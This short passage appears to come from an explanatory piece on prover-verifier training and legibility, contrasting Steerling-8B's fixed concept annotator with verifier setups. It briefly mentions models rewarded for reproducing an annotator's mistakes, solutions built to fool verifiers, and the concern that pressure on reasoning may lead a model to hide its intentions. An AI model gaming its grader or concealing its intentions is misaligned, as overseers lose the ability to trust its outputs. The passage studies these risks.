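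Steerling-8B's concept training lacks two features that helped here. Each new verifier learned from solutions that had fooled earlier ones, whereas Steerling-8B's annotator stays fixed, so training keeps rewarding the model for reproducing the annotator's mistakes. Grade-school problems also have known answers, so the reward could depend on whether a solution was correct. Guide Labs has no comparable answer key for whether a passage expresses "moral hazard" unless people provide one.

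Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another rewrite its solution for readers, to avoid the loss of accuracy. They also worried that pressure on a model's own reasoning could encourage it to hide its intentions. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tried the two-model approach, training a translator to make a fixed solver's solutions easier to check. It reports clearer solutions with no loss of accuracy but leaves human evaluation of the improvement to future work.
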